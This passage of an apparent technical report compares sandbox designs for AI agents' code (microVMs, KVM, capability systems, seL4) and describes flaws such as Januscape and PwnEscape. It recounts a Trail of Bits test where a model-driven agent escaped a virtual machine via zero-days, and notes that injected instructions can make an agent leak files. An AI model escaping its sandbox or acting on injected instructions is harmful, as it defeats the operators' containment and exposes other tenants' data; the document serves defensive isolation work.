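Suppose the script from the earlier example writes to `/work/results.csv` inside a microVM. Its system call switches the processor into privileged mode, as in a container, but the guest kernel handles the call. Intel and AMD processors have a guest mode with its own privileged and unprivileged levels, so the guest kernel can run directly on the processor, at close to full speed, without gaining any rights over the host. The guest kernel looks up the path, checks the file's permissions and stores the new data in its own page cache, all without involving the host kernel.

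Memory needs a further barrier, because a kernel can normally reach every address in the machine. Each kernel keeps maps that translate the addresses a program uses into physical addresses. In guest mode, the processor looks up the result in a second map, which only the host can change, to find the real location. This step is called second-stage translation. A guest with 128 MiB of memory has 32,768 pages of 4 KiB each, and the second map covers only those pages. The guest kernel can rewrite its own maps, but no address it produces leads to another guest's memory unless the processor has a flaw such as L1TF.

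The processor cannot complete every action in guest mode. When the guest uses a page that the second map does not cover yet, or signals a device, the processor saves the guest's state and switches to the host kernel. This switch is called an exit. On a Linux host, KVM handles the exit. It can add a missing page itself, but it leaves most device requests to the virtual machine monitor, an ordinary program on the host. The guest then continues from where it stopped.

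Eventually the guest kernel has to save the file to disk. The monitor emulates that disk, usually with one large file on the host. The guest's driver queues a request in the guest's memory and signals the device, which causes an exit. The monitor reads the request, checks that it falls within the guest's disk and writes the data to the host file using normal system calls. The request contains the data and its position on the disk, but no file name, so the host needs no code to interpret the guest's paths, users or permissions.

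### What host code can a guest still reach?

Code in a guest cannot make any of the host's system calls directly, but it can still supply input to several parts of the host:

- KVM, which handles exits and maintains the second memory map;
- the monitor, which interprets requests to the emulated devices;
- the host kernel's storage and networking code, which carries out those requests;
- the processor, with the side channels described earlier.

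An attacker who has taken over the guest kernel controls this input in detail, because the guest's device drivers are part of that kernel. Vercel plans for such an attacker. IT Brief New Zealand reports that each Vercel sandbox is a Linux container inside a Firecracker microVM, and that Vercel counts only the microVM as a security boundary. Vercel assumes that a customer's code is hostile, has root in the container and fully controls the guest kernel.

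The operator can also decide what the guest kernel contains. E2B, which rents out Firecracker sandboxes, says Copy Fail did not affect it because its guest kernels leave out the cryptography interface the exploit needed. Even with that interface, Copy Fail could have changed cached files only in the attacker's own guest, since each guest kernel has a separate page cache. Containers in the same guest would still have shared that cache.

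### Firecracker

Amazon built Firecracker to run many customers' programs on the same machines, and Agache, Brooker and colleagues described its design in 2020. Firecracker relies on KVM and replaces only the monitor. QEMU, an older monitor, can emulate graphics cards, sound cards, USB controllers and obsolete hardware, because people use it to run almost any operating system. The 2020 version of Firecracker emulated little more than a disk, a network card, a serial console and the part of a keyboard controller that a guest uses to restart. Emulating fewer devices leaves less code in which a hostile request could trigger a bug.

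Firecracker is written in Rust, which prevents most of the memory errors common in C. This protects only the monitor, because KVM and the rest of the host kernel are still mostly C.

A helper program called the jailer starts each monitor. It confines the monitor to a nearly empty directory, gives it its own namespaces and control group, and drops root privileges. Firecracker then applies a seccomp filter that allows only the system calls it needs. The monitor runs inside something much like a hardened container, and an attacker who took control of the monitor would also have to escape it. The jailer does not protect against a flaw in KVM or the host's networking code, because an attacker can exploit such a flaw without taking over the monitor.

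Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* gives the Firecracker project's own performance figures. A microVM boots in less than 125 milliseconds and needs less than 5 MiB of memory beyond what the guest uses, and one host can create up to 150 microVMs per second. The boot time excludes starting the agent's own tools, which may take longer. Creation speed is rarely the limit, since a service that starts a million sandboxes a day averages about 12 per second, well below the 150 that one host can create.

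### What do 1,000 microVMs cost in memory?

Memory is more likely to be the limit. At 5 MiB each, the monitors for 1,000 microVMs need just under 5 GiB. If each guest gets 128 MiB, the guests need another 125 GiB.

A memory allowance of 128 MiB suits a small web function better than a coding agent that compiles software. Anthropic's example of a hardened container has a 2-gigabyte limit. The table shows how the totals change with guest size.

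| Memory per guest | Total for 1,000 guests | Added by the monitors | Monitors' share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 MiB | 125 GiB | 5 GiB | 4% |
| 512 MiB | 500 GiB | 5 GiB | 1% |
| 2 GiB | 2,000 GiB | 5 GiB | 0.2% |

These totals assume that every guest uses its full allowance. The host can wait to supply each page until the guest first uses it, so an operator can assign guests more memory than the machine has. But a guest kernel tends to keep freed memory for its page cache, and the host cannot reuse that memory unless the guest returns it. Containers avoid this problem because they share one kernel and its page cache.

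Operators can reduce the overhead by shutting down idle sandboxes. Cloud Native Now describes Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project that can stop an idle environment and later resume it with its state intact. It works with gVisor and Kata Containers.

### Kata Containers, Cloud Hypervisor and Docker Sandboxes

Kata Containers lets operators keep their container tools. Kubernetes requests a pod in the usual way, from ordinary images, and Kata starts it inside a virtual machine. Kata can use Firecracker, QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor as the virtual machine monitor, and how much host code a guest can reach depends on which one the operator uses.

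Cloud Hypervisor, another monitor written in Rust, has more features than Firecracker. For example, it can add memory or processors to a running guest and give a guest direct access to hardware such as a GPU. These features make it practical for larger and longer-lived workloads, but they also add code that has to be correct. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, November 2026) describes how the coding platform Replit rebuilt its sandboxes as microVMs on Cloud Hypervisor and KVM. The new engine has to serve hundreds of millions of projects, so Replit wanted fast startup and flexible storage as well as stronger isolation.

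Docker Sandboxes runs microVMs on developers' own computers. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) explains that it has its own monitor and uses the virtualization built into each operating system: Apple's on a Mac, Microsoft's on Windows and KVM on Linux. A flaw in KVM therefore threatens only the Linux version.

Each sandbox contains a complete, private Docker Engine. The agent has root in the virtual machine and can build images or start privileged containers without any control over the host's Docker daemon. This removes the usual reason for mounting the Docker socket into an agent's container. Sandboxes also do not share image layers, which Docker's article describes as wasteful but worth it.

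The project folder is still shared with the host, so the agent can write a file there that the developer's tools later run, as with the coding tools that Pillar studied. Git hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically at certain steps, are especially easy to miss because they do not appear in Git's list of changes. Docker offers an option that gives the agent a separate branch, so the developer can review its work before merging it.

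| Software | What it is | What it runs on | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | A minimal monitor | KVM | Amazon Lambda, Fly.io, E2B, Vercel |
| Cloud Hypervisor | A monitor with more features | KVM or Microsoft's hypervisor | Replit |
| Kata Containers | A container runtime that starts virtual machines | Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor, QEMU and others | Northflank |
| Docker Sandboxes | A tool for running coding agents | Docker's own monitor | Individual developers |

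Docker's article also reports that a website took 104.6 seconds to build on the host and 88.6 seconds in a sandbox. The author treats the difference as noise and concludes that the microVM added almost nothing to the build time. But the author mentions using an Apple computer, and on a Mac, Docker's ordinary containers already run in a Linux virtual machine. If both builds ran in virtual machines, the test does not show how much speed a Linux server would lose by switching from containers to microVMs.

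### The Trail of Bits test

In August 2026, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for cybersecurity work, to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host. The host was Dinaburg's development computer, an AMD Zen 3 machine running QEMU and KVM on Debian 12, the previous stable release. Dinaburg counted three escapes and made the setup harder to escape after each of the first two.

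| Round | Patch state of the host | Components at fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kernel missing recent updates | KVM (the Januscape flaw) | The host froze |
| 2 | Newest kernel offered for Debian 12 | libslirp, a networking library | Escape |
| 3 | The same, with the newest libslirp and a minimal QEMU built from source | QEMU and other host software, including the kernel | Escape |

In the first round, the agent wrote its own exploit for a flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. After about an hour, the exploit froze the host, but the agent did not get to read the file. Dinaburg has no doubt that the exploit would have worked after some more revision, which is plausible given what followed.

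In the second round, the weak point was libslirp, which connects the virtual machine to the network. Debian 12 still shipped version 4.7.0, which had a published vulnerability, CVE-2026-9539. The agent combined this vulnerability with another bug that libslirp's developers had fixed without giving it a CVE number. A scanner that compares installed software with lists of known vulnerabilities could have warned Dinaburg about the first bug but not the second.

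The third round took roughly 12 hours. The agent first tried the host's printing service, which also had a known flaw, but AppArmor blocked it. It then tried to read host memory through processor flaws, because Dinaburg had turned off the kernel's defenses against them, but the results were too unreliable to use. Finally, it searched the source code of the kernel, QEMU and related libraries, and found three zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix yet. In one, QEMU did not check whether a region of the guest's memory overlapped another that should have been locked. The agent also used a kernel flaw that developers had already fixed, but Debian had not shipped the fix because nobody had recognized the bug as a security problem.

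The test was easier than a real escape in some respects. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, because Dinaburg expected failed attempts to crash the guest. It could examine the host's software and settings directly, while a confined agent would have to infer them. Dinaburg also restarted the computer each time it froze. An operator of a shared service would probably investigate a machine that kept freezing, although the agent might have learned what it needed by then.

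The holes used in the test's second round stayed open even with every available Debian update installed, because Debian had missed one fix and the other was not labelled as a security fix. An agent that reads the public source code can find such fixes itself. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) cites the results as a reason to use virtual machines with less exposed code and to patch faster.

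### Januscape

Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), the KVM flaw from the first round, affects hosts that allow nested virtualization, in which guests run virtual machines of their own. The processor can translate an address in two stages, but a program in a nested guest needs three: to the nested guest's memory, then to the outer guest's, and then to the host's. KVM handles the extra stage in software by merging some of the address maps into "shadow" pages. To save work, it reuses a shadow page that matches the one it needs.

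The bug arose because KVM checked that a shadow page referred to the right part of the guest's memory, but not that it had the right role, which covers properties such as its level in the map. KVM could therefore reuse a page in the wrong role, lose track of a mapping, and keep using memory it had already released. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*, this could crash the host or possibly let a guest escape to it.

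The fix adds one line, according to the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*. KVM now reuses a shadow page only if both the location and the role match. An earlier repair had dealt with mismatched locations but left a similar hole open for mismatched roles, according to the kernel developers' note reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53359* (2026). The runc maintainers' 2019 fix was also too narrow.

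Red Hat notes that an attacker needs privileged access inside the guest to exploit the flaw. That is an obstacle on a company's web server, but not in a sandbox whose agent has root from the start. Ubuntu says the flaw became public on July 6, 2026, affects both Intel and AMD machines, and must be fixed in the host's kernel. A customer who rents virtual machines therefore depends on the cloud provider to install the fix.

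Operators can turn off nested virtualization if their sandboxes do not need it. A service that runs microVMs inside rented virtual machines needs it, because its sandboxes are nested guests. Vercel avoids this need by renting whole physical machines from Amazon.

### Vercel's challenge

On August 18, 2026, Vercel offered a total of $1 million to researchers who could break the isolation of its sandboxes. It required a working demonstration and paid nothing for findings based only on reading code. Within three days of starting, Yibelo, a researcher at the security firm pwn.ai, found the only flaw that Vercel rated Critical.

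The flaw was in the part of the host kernel that handles IPv4 network traffic, as AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) explains. Early reports wrongly placed it in KVM. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) quotes an October 3 post in which Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called it a KVM flaw. The CVE number is official, although it looks like a placeholder. Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026) reproduces the record, which dates from October 15 and lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

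The flaw involves checksums, which receivers use to detect damaged packets. To save work, a guest can leave the calculation of a packet's checksum to the host and specify where in the packet to write the result. The host kernel did not check that this position was outside the IPv4 header, the part that holds the packet's addresses and describes its layout. The kernel could therefore overwrite a header it had already checked. Later code used the altered header, miscalculated the header's length and accessed the wrong parts of memory.

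The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) cites Vercel's report on the challenge, which confirms that the flaw leaked host memory from its production sandboxes. Each packet could leak about 32 bytes, and the guest could keep sending packets. Yibelo also crashed a host and ran code on it as root, but only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Vercel says none of the submitted reports demonstrated access to customers' data.

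The leak was faster than the side channels described earlier. L1TF Reloaded needed about 32 seconds to read as much data as one of these packets carried. If a guest sent 10,000 such packets per second, it would receive 320 kilobytes of host memory per second, though much of that data could be repeated or meaningless.

The fix changes five places in the networking code so that the kernel checks the position before it writes a checksum. The developers describe this as an extra layer of defense and say a fuller check, which would reject such packets when they enter the kernel, still needs work. AlmaLinux had patched kernels ready for testing on October 16, one day after the CVE record appeared. It traces the vulnerable code to changes made in 2008 and 2010.

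Yibelo found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandboxes and considers them better hardened than the industry norm. Vercel had also placed its network controls on the host, where code in the guest cannot switch them off. This protects well against data theft, but the host then has to process packets from a hostile guest kernel. A sandbox without a network card could not have sent those packets. A firewall on the host is weaker protection, since the host kernel may have to process a packet before rejecting it.

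Yibelo used GPT-5.6 Sol as the main tool for analyzing code, while people chose the research direction and tested the results. The work was therefore less autonomous than Dinaburg's test, but the target was a commercial service with strong defenses.

### Would a minimal microVM have held?

Dinaburg concludes that an ordinary virtual machine can no longer contain a sufficiently capable agent. One reply is that a desktop QEMU setup is much easier to attack than a minimal microVM. Edera's *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* accepts the test's findings and argues that isolation comes in degrees. Edera has an interest in that argument because it sells isolation software, but readers can check the argument against the individual flaws.

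| Flaw | Where it was | Would a Firecracker host have been exposed? |
|---|---|---|
| Januscape | KVM | Only if guests could use nested virtualization |
| The two libslirp bugs | QEMU's networking library | No, because Firecracker does not use libslirp |
| Overlapping memory regions | QEMU | No, because Firecracker has its own monitor |
| The repair that Debian missed | Host kernel | Possibly, depending on the kernel and its settings |
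| PwnEscape | Host kernel's IPv4 code | Yes |

The reply is right about most of the Trail of Bits test. Firecracker would have removed the route used in the second round and at least one of the flaws used in the third. Dinaburg also had the agent attack a Firecracker machine, and the agent crashed the host but did not escape. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because by the method Marchand and colleagues use for their benchmark, one failed attempt is compatible with a true success rate of up to 79%. On a shared host, the crash alone would have stopped every other tenant's work.

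PwnEscape is a harder case for microVMs, because Vercel already used Firecracker. A separate kernel still stops the many exploits that work only against the kernel a program runs on, so iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* goes a little too far when it describes the result as undercutting the idea of protecting a sandbox with several layers. But the host's kernel is still large, even if the monitor is small. Firecracker sends a guest's network traffic through that kernel, whereas libslirp handles much of the work in an ordinary process. Removing libslirp eliminated its bugs, but privileged code now handles the guest's packets, and a mistake there can be more serious.

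MicroVMs have also been vulnerable less often than containers, as far as public disclosures show. Besides Januscape and PwnEscape, there is CVE-2026-53360, which let a guest gain root on the host, according to a July 2026 message on the Openwall mailing list. It affects only hosts that run guests under SEV-SNP, an AMD feature that encrypts a guest's memory to protect it from the host. If operators installed each fix seven days after disclosure, a host vulnerable to all three flaws would have been exposed for at most 21 of the 108 days from July 6 to October 22, or 19% of the time. A host without nested virtualization or SEV-SNP would have been exposed only to PwnEscape, for 7 days, or 6% of the time.

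The earlier container example assumed three usable flaws in six weeks and gave 50% for the same patching delay, so the comparison is rough. The count of virtual machine flaws also depends on how hard people look. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel counted exploits that give root to a local user, not escapes from a guest. PwnEscape and the flaws in Dinaburg's third round both came from AI-assisted searches that lasted hours or days, and a longer search of KVM and the networking code behind it could find more.

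## What would a capability-based operating system change?

On Linux, a program normally has all the access of the user who started it. If a developer runs a script that draws a chart, the script can also read the developer's SSH keys and every project on the disk. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. A script opens a file by supplying only the file's name, and the kernel checks whether the user running the script may open it.

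A program in a container still runs with a user's permissions and opens files by name, but the user has fewer permissions and there are fewer files to name. In an object-capability system, each program starts with no access, and another program has to give it a capability for everything it needs. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it in certain ways. In a design that two MIT researchers published in 1966, the system keeps a list of capabilities for each computation, and the computation refers to each capability by its position in the list. A program can ask to read item 3, but it cannot add an entry of its own or refer to anything that is not on the list.

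Linux capabilities are much broader than object capabilities, which can cover a single file. Miller and colleagues give the example of `CAP_CHOWN`, which lets a program change the ownership of any file on the system.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy came to see capabilities as necessary after an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write to its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write there.

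The compiler had some rights from Tymshare and others from the user, and no way to specify which to use. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sets of rights. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

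Several of the runc flaws follow the same pattern, with runc as the deputy and a malicious image in the user's role. The fixes keep a handle to the right file, which is a capability technique in a system that otherwise identifies files by name.

An AI agent can be a confused deputy too, because it has its user's rights and reads text written by strangers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities as the remedy. They help if the agent gives each tool access only to what the current task requires, but less so if the agent itself can read a private file and send messages, since injected instructions can make it send the file using access it legitimately has.

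### A script with one file, one folder and no network

Suppose an agent writes a script that reads `sales.csv` and saves a chart in the folder `charts`. On a capability-based system, a trusted launcher could run it like this:

1. The launcher has access to the whole project. From this it derives a read-only capability for `sales.csv` and a capability for creating and writing files in `charts`.
2. It creates a process with a fixed amount of memory and processor time, and gives the process these two capabilities.
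3. The script uses them to read the data and save the chart. If a hostile package in the script looks for SSH keys, it has no capability for them. It cannot send the sales data out either, because it has no capability for the network service.
4. When the script finishes, the launcher revokes both capabilities and reclaims the memory.

A container with one read-only mount, one writable mount and no network gives the script nearly the same access. But a forgotten container setting often leaves a program with too much access, whereas a forgotten capability leaves it with too little. On a capability-based system, the script could also pass on part of its access without an administrator's help, for example by running its CSV parser in a separate process that can use only the input file.

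Both versions let the script copy the sales data into `charts`, where another program may later publish it. The script could also write a file there that a developer's tools later run, as in the attacks Pillar demonstrated.

### Can anyone limit or revoke a capability?

Miller and colleagues argue that a program can pass a capability only through a channel that it also has a capability to use. If two scripts have no channel between them, neither can give the other anything. This argument answers critics who have long objected that programs can pass capabilities to anyone, and that nobody can take them back. The first objection does apply where a capability is just a secret string, such as an API key, because any channel that carries data can then carry the capability.

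To make access revocable, the launcher can give the script a capability for a small program that forwards requests to the file service, instead of a capability for the file service itself. When the launcher tells the forwarder to stop, the script's capability and every copy the script has passed on become useless.

Frantz (2015), in a mailing-list message named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the model. The complaint is partly fair, since someone has to set up the forwarder before granting access. But the forwarder is an ordinary program and needs no change to the underlying system. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, trace the supposed proofs that capabilities cannot support revocation to analyses that considered only who held which rights. Such analyses ignore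 what a program like the forwarder does with its rights.

Auditing is a more lasting difficulty. On an ordinary system, an administrator can check a file's permissions to see who can use it, but on a capability system, the administrator may have to search every program that could hold a capability for the file. Auditing is manageable for short-lived sandboxes, because the launcher can record what it grants and revoke everything at the end, but it is harder for long-running services that exchange capabilities.

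### How seL4 uses capabilities

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves nearly everything to ordinary processes. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts it at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for a mainstream operating system. Heiser leads the research group at UNSW Sydney that created it. File systems, network code and device drivers all run outside the kernel, so an attacker who takes over one of them does not automatically control the rest.

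A capability in seL4 refers to an object that the kernel manages, such as a page of memory, a thread or a communication channel. The kernel stores the capabilities, so processes can use but not edit them. Because seL4 has no files, the script's capability for `sales.csv` would refer to a channel on which a file server accepts only requests to read that file. The operator would then have to trust the file server as well as the kernel.

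seL4 also controls memory through capabilities. When the system starts, the kernel gives nearly all free memory to the first process, which divides it among the others. A process that wants to create a thread has to supply the memory for the kernel's records of that thread. One sandbox therefore cannot use up kernel memory that another needs. Revocation is part of the kernel: a process that gave away a capability can cancel it, along with all the capabilities that others derived from it.

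### What do the proofs establish?

The proofs, which a computer has checked, cover several properties. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* explains the main ones:

- **Functional correctness:** the kernel's C code does exactly what its specification describes. This rules out buffer overflows like the one in CVE-2022-0185.
- **Integrity:** a program cannot change data without authorization.
- **Confidentiality:** a program cannot learn another program's data without authorization, except through timing.

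In some configurations, another proof shows that the compiled program matches the C code, so the operator does not have to trust the compiler.

The proofs do not cover programs outside the kernel. A flaw like Copy Fail could still occur in a file server that caches files, and could affect everyone who uses that server.

The original correctness proof of seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C, according to Heiser. At that rate, verifying Linux's 40 million lines would take about 52,000 person-years. The actual figure would be higher, because the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. AI systems that write proofs could reduce the labor, but someone would still have to specify what the code should do.

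The proofs also apply only to particular processors and settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, a 2026 announcement about 64-bit Arm processors.

| Processor | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Do the proofs cover support for virtual machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Functional correctness only |
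| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | Yes | No | No | No |

The 64-bit Arm result is the most relevant to running agents' code. Barry (2026) explains that its security proofs include virtual processors, which a Linux guest needs. On x86, which most cloud servers use, the code that runs guests has no proof.

All these proofs assume a single processor core. The plan for larger machines is to run a separate copy of seL4 on each core, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the proofs of that version for the third quarter of 2028. Until those proofs are finished, a fully proved system could use only one core of a 64-core server.

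### What the proofs assume

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions the seL4 proofs depend on. The processor must work as described, and about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of startup code must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The operator must also configure the system correctly. For example, the integrity proof offers no protection between two sandboxes if the operator lets them write to each other's memory.

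According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the proved code since 2009. The rest of the kernel has had serious flaws. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed one on x86 that let a guest and its virtual machine monitor together run code in the kernel. It also fixed a crash that affected even proved configurations on 32-bit Arm. The kernel could try to clean the cache for memory that was no longer mapped, and the proof had only assumed that cache operations were correct.

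Releases of seL4 have fixed crashes in virtual machine support that its proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) corrected one that had been present on x86 since version 4. Version 17.0.0 followed an audit of the code outside the proofs, and the foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting several of the problems. This record is good evidence that the proofs work, but an operator who chooses an unproved configuration benefits much less from them.

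A proof about a program that runs on seL4 also relies on the kernel's system calls behaving as its manual describes. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has fully proved this in the form such a proof requires. Anyone proving the launcher in the example correct would therefore have to assume part of the kernel's behavior.

### Time protection

Because the confidentiality proof excludes timing, a script on seL4 could still learn about its neighbors through the processor's caches. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, propose that the kernel prevent such leaks just as it prevents unauthorized memory access. They divide programs into security domains, and their version of seL4 separates the domains in three ways:

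- It divides the large shared caches. The address of a piece of data determines which part of the cache can hold it, so the kernel can give each domain memory that uses a different part. This technique is called cache coloring.
- It gives each domain its own copy of the kernel, because timing can reveal the use of shared code even if nobody can change it.
- When a core switches domains, it clears the small caches and other internal records that it cannot divide.

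Clearing a cache takes longer if the previous domain changed a lot of data, so the delay could itself leak information. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) therefore has the kernel wait until a fixed time before it starts the next domain. Suppose clearing takes between 10 and 50 microseconds. If the next domain always starts 50 microseconds after the previous one stops, it cannot measure how long the clearing took. This gap takes up just under 5% of the processor's time with time slices of 1 millisecond, and about 0.5% with slices of 10 milliseconds.

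Ge and colleagues closed all the channels they studied with little slowdown, but found that x86 processors could not support perfect time protection. Sison explains that the x86 and Arm processors in this work had no instructions for clearing some of their internal records. On x86, software also could not clear the first-level cache without clearing all the others, which is slow. Cheshire, a RISC-V design from a collaboration with ETH Zurich, adds the missing features.

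*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) treats timing as a kind of storage, which makes it easier to prove that timing channels are absent. If one domain cannot leave anything in the hardware that affects another domain's speed, the second cannot learn about the first by timing its own work. The proofs for seL4 were still unfinished in mid-2026. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes a plan that starts with domains that never communicate and adds protected communication later. A useful sandbox needs the later stage because it has to return its results.

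### Capsicum, Fuchsia, CHERI and WebAssembly

Other systems use capabilities without seL4's proofs, and some run existing software more easily.

**Capsicum** adds capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. It builds on file descriptors, the numbered handles that Unix programs use for open files, which Miller and colleagues consider close to object capabilities. In the chart example, a launcher would open `sales.csv` and `charts`, limit what each handle allows, and switch the process into capability mode. The process could then no longer open files by their ordinary paths. Many programs need changes because they open libraries and settings files as they run. Capsicum also leaves the whole FreeBSD kernel in the trusted computing base.

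**Fuchsia** is Google's operating system built around capabilities. Its kernel, Zircon, gives processes handles to resources, and a program receives only the files and services that the system routes to it. Fuchsia can run some Linux programs through Starnix, which answers Linux system calls outside the kernel, much as gVisor does. Zircon is small compared with Linux, but it has no proof like seL4's.

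**CHERI** puts capabilities into the processor. An ordinary pointer is just a memory address, and a program can calculate any address. A CHERI pointer also records which range of memory it covers and what the program may do there. The processor keeps a hidden tag that shows whether a pointer is genuine, and clears the tag if a program tampers with the pointer. If the library that reads `sales.csv` has a buffer overflow, the processor stops the write that would go past the end of the buffer. CHERI does not control access to files or networks, so it complements an operating system's capabilities. It also needs software support to catch a program that uses memory after releasing it.

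**WebAssembly** is a compact program format that browsers and other software can run. A WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can call only the outside functions that its runtime provides. WASI, a standard set of such functions, lets a program access files through folders the runtime has opened for it. The chart script would need one folder containing only `sales.csv` and another for its output. Python can run this way, but packages with compiled parts need a version compiled for WebAssembly. Standard WASI also cannot start other programs, which rules out much of what a coding agent does in a shell.

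| System | What enforces the capabilities | Maturity | Record of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsicum | The FreeBSD kernel | On by default since FreeBSD 10 in 2014; protects tools such as `tcpdump` | One file-copying call missed a rights check (CVE-2023-5369); a kernel memory error could allow an escape (CVE-2024-43102) |
| Fuchsia | The Zircon kernel | In Google's Nest Hub displays since 2021 | Programs could read the kernel log without the required capability (CVE-2022-0882) |
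| CHERI | The processor | Prototype boards and designs for small devices; absent from mainstream server processors | Too little real use to judge |
| WebAssembly with WASI | The runtime and its compiler | WebAssembly is in all major browsers and some cloud services; WASI is newer | A compiler error in the Wasmtime runtime let programs reach memory outside their own (CVE-2023-26489) |

These flaws include missing checks in the enforcement code, so using capabilities does not make that code correct. WebAssembly is probably the easiest of the four to try for short calculations, because its runtime works on an ordinary Linux host. But a flaw in the runtime can expose that host unless the operator adds another sandbox around the runtime.

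### Running Linux on seL4

Most model-generated code is written for Linux, with a shell, a package manager and thousands of existing packages. seL4 has none of these. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, can run application code written in Python, but that is far from supporting everything an agent might install. An operator would therefore usually run Linux in a virtual machine on seL4.

On a proved 64-bit Arm configuration, the guarantee then covers the boundary around the guest. Hostile code that took over the guest's Linux kernel could still reach only the memory and channels that the operator gave the guest. Programs inside the guest would have ambient authority again, and containers there could attack each other through flaws such as Copy Fail. The chart script's two capabilities would become two virtual disks, one of them read-only, that the whole guest could use.

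Running a guest on seL4 resembles running a microVM on a much smaller host kernel. The smaller kernel matters for a flaw like PwnEscape, which was in Linux's privileged network code. On seL4, network code runs as an ordinary process. An attacker who took over that process might read other guests' traffic, but would not control the kernel.

Each guest also has its own unprivileged virtual machine monitor, so an attacker who takes over the monitor should gain little. The x86 flaw fixed in July 2026 broke this protection for an attacker who controlled both the guest and its monitor.

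Drivers weaken the guarantee further. Heiser reports that the LionsOS Ethernet driver has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux version. Rewriting every driver is impractical, so LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine. Hardware called an IOMMU limits which memory the device can reach. This is sensible protection, but the seL4 Foundation says none of the proved configurations account for the IOMMU.

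GPUs make this gap important because they constantly read and write memory directly. seL4's confidentiality proof applies only when such access is disabled, according to NICTA (2013), the Australian research center where the proof originated. An operator who adds a GPU therefore has to trust the IOMMU settings and, if several tenants share the GPU, the GPU's own separation of their data.

seL4 already works in practice in other settings, including drones and NIO's electric cars. These systems have mostly fixed components, and Heiser says most successful projects relied on seL4's creators or hired several UNSW graduates. An agent service has to create and delete sandboxes all day. The company Neutrality is building a closer match, a cloud platform called Atoll that uses seL4 to separate customers' workloads on ordinary hardware. The seL4 Foundation describes it as extending the kernel's proof,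 which it would need to do to cover guests on x86 servers.

Even a fully verified kernel enforces only the access rules that someone chose. If OpenAI's sandboxes in July 2026 had run on seL4 with a capability for the package mirror, the kernel would have delivered the agents' requests as specified, and the agents could still have reached the internet.

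## How should isolation be chosen and tested for a given workload?

An operator can narrow the choice by answering five questions in order. The early answers often make the later ones easier. For example, code in a sandbox with no secrets and no network connection has little to steal and nowhere to send it, so the operator can use a weaker barrier.

1. Who can influence the code? This includes anyone who writes a web page, package or support ticket that the agent reads. A hardened container is enough if the operator's own staff review everything that runs. If strangers can influence the code, or a model that can find exploits writes it, the sandbox needs a separate kernel, from either gVisor or a microVM.
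2. What does the sandbox hold? The operator should remove every credential that a proxy outside the sandbox could add to requests instead.
3. Who shares the machine? Customers who do not trust each other need separate sandboxes with separate kernels. Those with very valuable keys may need separate machines, because of hardware leaks.
4. What must the code reach? The operator should start with no network and add one service at a time, since each one joins the trusted computing base.
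5. How fast does the host get patches? A microVM on a host that gets kernel fixes once a month may protect less than gVisor on a host that gets them within days.

Podala Narasimha argues that serious harm usually requires untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate outside or change something, so a session should not have all three unless a person approves it. A coding agent that reads a stranger's repository, holds private code and has internet access meets all three conditions, and network access is often the easiest of these to remove.

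### A coding assistant on a laptop

The developer is the only user, but strangers write much of what the agent reads, and the laptop holds SSH keys, cloud credentials and personal files. The best default is a microVM that contains a copy of the project and no credentials. NVIDIA's guidance for coding agents also recommends a separate kernel, which a microVM provides.

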